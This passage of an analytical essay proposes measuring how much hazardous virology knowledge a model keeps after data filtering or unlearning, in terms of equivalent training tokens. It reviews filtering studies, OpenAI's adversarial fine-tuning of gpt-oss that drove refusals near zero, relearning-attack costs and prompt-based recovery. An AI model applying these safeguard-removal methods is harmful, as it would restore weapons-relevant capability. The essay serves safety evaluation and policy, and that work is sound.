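Chen and colleagues report this as a 33 percent relative reduction. Each accuracy has an error of 0.4 points, so the reduction could be from about 28 to 39 percent. By the same measure, O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter achieved a 46 percent reduction on WMDP's biology questions. But Chen and colleagues' unfiltered model scored less than 9 points above guessing, so filtering had little knowledge to remove.

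A reader can't convert this result into an equivalent exposure. Chen and colleagues measured perplexity on prose and code, but they tested hazardous knowledge only with multiple-choice questions, and they don't report how much hazardous text got past the filter. However, they had already done the step that needs the most compute, training models at several filter thresholds. Each is an ordinary model trained on the text its filter let through, so estimating the hazardous tokens left at each threshold would give a rough calibration curve.

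A developer who only filters the training data can estimate the missed tokens directly, without the curve. In the earlier frontier example, the corpus has 30 trillion tokens, of which 75 billion are virology. A filter that misses 2 percent of the virology leaves 1.5 billion tokens, or about one in 20,000. If the missed documents are of average length, a random sample of 2 million documents would contain about 100 of them, enough to estimate the total to within about 10 percent. A language model could screen the sample for them. If it also wrongly flagged one harmless document in a thousand, that would add about 2,000, and experts could read all 2,100. The estimate would still be too low if the language model missed the same unusual passages as the filter.

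Other figures that developers might publish are poor substitutes for this audit. O'Brien and colleagues report that their keyword filter removed about 10 percent of the training data, but that figure doesn't determine how much hazardous material is left. A classifier's score on test documents doesn't determine it either. Chen and colleagues' best classifier had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.96 on synthetic documents, and the one they used, which needs less compute, had 0.94. When they combined the two into a two-step filter, the resulting model did slightly better on the hazardous questions than the unfiltered model. They suspect that real training documents differ too much from the synthetic ones.

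### OpenAI's fine-tuning test

OpenAI released the open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. Because anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, OpenAI tested adversarially fine-tuned versions of the larger one before release. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that these versions did not reach OpenAI's "High" level of capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity.

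For the tests described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise, data on the dangerous subject and a computing budget of millions of dollars. They used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero, and trained it on biology problems with access to a web browser. On one set of long-form biology questions, the released model had scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the human experts. The fine-tuned version scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one of four biology benchmarks and lower on the other three.

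gpt-oss had filtered training data too. OpenAI reused the CBRN filters from GPT-4o, an earlier model, and Wallace and colleagues add that the company cut several biology datasets by a factor of about two. That factor is the nearest thing to a token count in these accounts, but it is relative, and a reader would need to know how many tokens remained.

OpenAI's cut to gpt-oss's biology data had no visible effect. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way. After both were given the same training not to refuse, they did about equally well on biology. A calibration curve could have predicted this. On the invented curve $L(n) = 1 + 20\,n^{-0.2}$, halving 75 billion tokens raises the loss by only 0.02 nats. A filter that left in 2 percent of the text would raise it by 0.16 nats above the unfiltered level,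 and one that left in 0.2 percent would raise it by 0.33. The comparison tested only the cut, so it does not show what the CBRN filters achieved.

Outsiders can measure gpt-oss's forget loss because its weights are public, but they lack reference models trained on OpenAI's other data. Post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, also changes how well a model predicts plain text, so the released version may not be comparable with a reference model that has only been pretrained.

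### Two announcements from 2026

Meta released an open-weight model with 816 billion parameters in October 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports additional safety post-training, "strong safeguards across risk categories measured", and compliance with the thresholds in the company's own framework. It refers readers to a model card for detailed results. The announcement mentions neither filtering nor unlearning, so it gives no removal result to convert into a token count. If the extra post-training works by teaching the model to refuse, an attacker could try the method that Wallace and colleagues used on gpt-oss.

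Anthropic's work on GRAM, the method with removable modules, does measure remaining capability, as a compute ratio. But Roland and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that nobody had applied GRAM to Anthropic's production models, and *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* adds that the company isn't sure it will ever do so. A GRAM model with four modules has 16 configurations, and eight of them leave out virology. Each of those eight could retain a different amount of virology knowledge, because text on cybersecurity or nuclear physics may teach the model a little virology.

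| Model | What the developer reports | Could a reader derive an equivalent exposure? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's filtered research models | Accuracy above guessing | No, but counts of missed text would allow it |
| gpt-oss | Benchmarks after hostile fine-tuning, and expert judgement | No, the cut in biology data is only relative |
| Muse Spark Open (announcement) | Safety thresholds met | No |
| GRAM research models | Compute ratio | At most an upper limit, where the filtered model's data are known |

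### What thresholds, evaluators and the law ask about

Companies define their risk thresholds by what a person could do with a model's help. OpenAI's High level in biology requires "meaningful counterfactual uplift to novice actors", meaning the model helps beginners create known biological threats when they otherwise couldn't. O'Brien and colleagues quote similar wording from other developers. Google DeepMind warned that later versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro might reach a critical level of "harmful novice uplift", and Anthropic activated stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 because it "could not rule out" significant help to people with basic scientific training. An equivalent exposure can't show whether a model has reached such a threshold unless somebody also establishes how much a novice gains from a model with that exposure.

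OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would add much to what people could already get from other open models. It found that on most biology tests, another open model scored at or near the same level. A token count compares a model with a hypothetical one trained by the same developer, so it doesn't measure this either. Placing a competitor's model on the same curve would give only a rough comparison, because its tokenizer and other training data would differ.

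METR (2025), an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method for gpt-oss and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. The recommendations METR considered most urgent included further checks on ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures, and fine-tuning on data that more closely resembled that test. The checks mattered because an earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, and OpenAI reran every model on a corrected version. Both recommendations were meant to give a more reliable estimate of what the model can do, regardless of what its training data contained.

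The EU's AI Act exempts open-source developers from some duties, but Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that the exemption doesn't cover frontier models. A company therefore can't rely on open weights to avoid those duties for a frontier model, and its documentation would be a natural place to report how much capability was removed.

### Where the unit helps

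A token count would help most while a developer is still deciding how much to filter. Test scores show whether a filter worked only after the developer has trained the model. With a calibration curve, the developer can estimate beforehand the likely gain from catching another billion tokens or halving a dataset.

A common unit also helps developers compare domains, because the same rise in loss means something different in each. If a model retains the equivalent of 2 million tokens in one domain and 200 million in another, the developer can see where the filter needs work. The size of the domain matters too, because 2 million tokens may be most of the text written in a niche programming language but a tiny fraction of the text about virology.

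Tokens are easier to picture than nats, but a token count can mislead readers about how much a model knows. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, or about a hundred research papers. A small language model trained once on a hundred virology papers would know far less about virology than a person who had studied them. Shilov and colleagues' untreated Wikipedia model was trained on at least 137 million tokens of biology, the length of nearly 14,000 papers, and was still too weak for the WMDP questions. A developer can prevent this misunderstanding by publishing the exam score of a reference model with the same exposure, provided that the model is large enough for the exam.

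### Some tokens matter more than others

A single accurate protocol may be more useful to a weapon-maker than millions of tokens of encyclopedia text, but equivalent exposure barely reflects the difference. Suppose the held-out test text has 10 million tokens, including a 3,000-token passage that describes a procedure the model learned from another document. If learning the procedure lowered the loss on that passage from 2 nats per token to zero, the average loss would fall by 0.0006 nats. At a loss of 2.0 on the invented curve, that changes the equivalent exposure by 0.3 percent, far less than the noise between training runs.

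The best reply is to test the same reference models on several kinds of text. Experts could sort held-out documents into categories such as textbooks, research papers and laboratory protocols, and the developer could draw a separate curve for each. This takes no extra training. A treated model might match a reference model trained with 1 million forget tokens on textbooks but one trained with 20 million on protocols, in which case the developer should give more weight to the larger figure. Wallace and colleagues' results support testing these kinds of text separately. Their fine-tuned model did well on written biology questions but remained worse than human experts at debugging protocols, even after training aimed at that skill.

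Separate curves still wouldn't detect a single memorized document. To detect one, a developer would have to prompt the model for the document or measure memorization.

### The price of an attack

An equivalent exposure of 1 million tokens describes how much capability the model still has. Readers could easily mistake it for the amount of text an attacker would need to restore the missing capability, which a relearning test measures more directly.

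Even a count of relearning tokens is a poor guide to cost. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models with 6.9 billion parameters on 300 million tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that takes $1.2 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs, or less than nine hours on one GPU at the speed assumed earlier, and costs about $17 at $2 an hour. Finding 300 million tokens of relevant text, and knowing which of them matter, would cost far more. The attacker imagined by Wallace and colleagues could spend tens of thousands of times as much on computing and would also need skill in reinforcement learning.

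Compute figures are easy to misread in the same way. A compute slowdown of 100 doesn't mean that restoring the capability takes 100 times as much compute, or that it takes 99 percent of the compute for a full training run. Anthropic's summary of GRAM describes attempts to bypass the protection as "relatively more difficult and expensive" at larger scales. The experiment behind it used a fixed fine-tuning budget, so it didn't measure the cost of a successful attack at any size.

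A developer can answer this objection by publishing the two figures separately and describing the assumed attacker. If a model still has a high equivalent exposure, people can use the capability without attacking the weights, so the count is informative even when an attack would be easy.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

Loss usually falls smoothly as a model trains on more forget text, but a dangerous ability may not emerge smoothly. Suppose a model must get all 20 steps of a procedure right. If it gets each step right 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, it completes the procedure 12 percent of the time. At 98 percent per step, it succeeds 67 percent of the time. A modest gain in knowledge can therefore move a model from usually failing to usually succeeding, and a reader who sees only a token count can't tell which to expect.

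Reference models help here because a developer can test them for the ability itself. If models trained on 10 million forget tokens fail and those trained on 100 million succeed, the developer knows roughly how many tokens make a model dangerous and can set a limit well below that number. The reference models would need the same post-training and tools as the released model, since both affect what a model can do with its knowledge. They would also need to be large enough to succeed. Calibration may be too expensive for a frontier model, and a limit found with small models could be too high, because a larger model can do more with the same number of forget tokens.

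### Information in the prompt

A model can also use knowledge that it never learned in training, as O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did with information in their prompts. Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss a browser because earlier work at OpenAI had found that browsing substantially improves results on biological risk tests. Muse Spark Open accepts a million tokens of context, slightly more than the 965,000 tokens that SGTM's largest model retained in the Spanish experiment. A user could therefore paste in more text than a model had effectively learned from after successful capability removal, although reading text in a prompt isn't the same as training on it. Chen and colleagues left recovery through prompting to future work.

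One can reply that removal still helps against users who don't know what to look for, and that companies hosting their own models can screen prompts and searches. With open weights, nobody can enforce that screening. A better reply is to measure the effect. A developer could put the same relevant documents $c$ into the prompts of the treated model and the reference models, and calculate the forget loss on other text about the subject. This gives an open-book version of equivalent exposure:

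$$L_c(n_c^*) = \ell_c ,$$

where $L_c$ is the calibration curve with the documents present and $\ell_c$ is the treated model's loss under the same conditions. The shape of the curve would be as informative as the result. If $L_c(n)$ is nearly flat, a model that has read no virology predicts the text almost as well as one that has read a great deal, so removal gives little protection against someone who already has the documents. If the curve stays steep, the model needs background knowledge to make use of them. Nobody seems to have run this test.

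### What a usable figure has to state

The statement "The model retains 2 million tokens' worth of virology" is incomplete. The table uses an invented release to show what a developer would have to add.

| What to state | Invented example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Treated model | 8 billion parameters, measured before post-training | Post-training may have changed the loss |
| Reference models | Same size, tokenizer, retain data and schedule, one pass | A smaller reference model can overstate exposure |
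| Forget distribution | English-language virology papers from a published list of journals | Nobody knows what one token stands for |
| Evaluation text | 5 million held-out tokens of papers, and 200,000 of protocols scored separately | Ordinary prose can hide knowledge of protocols |
| Range of the curve | Reference models with 0, 1, 3 and 10 million forget tokens | An extrapolation can look like a measurement |
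| Uncertainty | 1.4 to 2.9 million tokens, from repeated runs of the treated and reference models | Readers may take chance differences for real ones |
| Prompt and tools | No documents supplied, no browser | Readers may assume that the figure covers models that can search |

If the treated model's loss falls outside the range of the curve, the developer should report a limit or state that the model has no equivalent exposure, instead of extrapolating.

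The retain data would be the hardest to get from a company, for the competitive and copyright reasons that Biderman gives. An outside evaluator could inspect the data in confidence and confirm that the reference models were trained on the same mixture. The company could then publish the curve without publishing the data.
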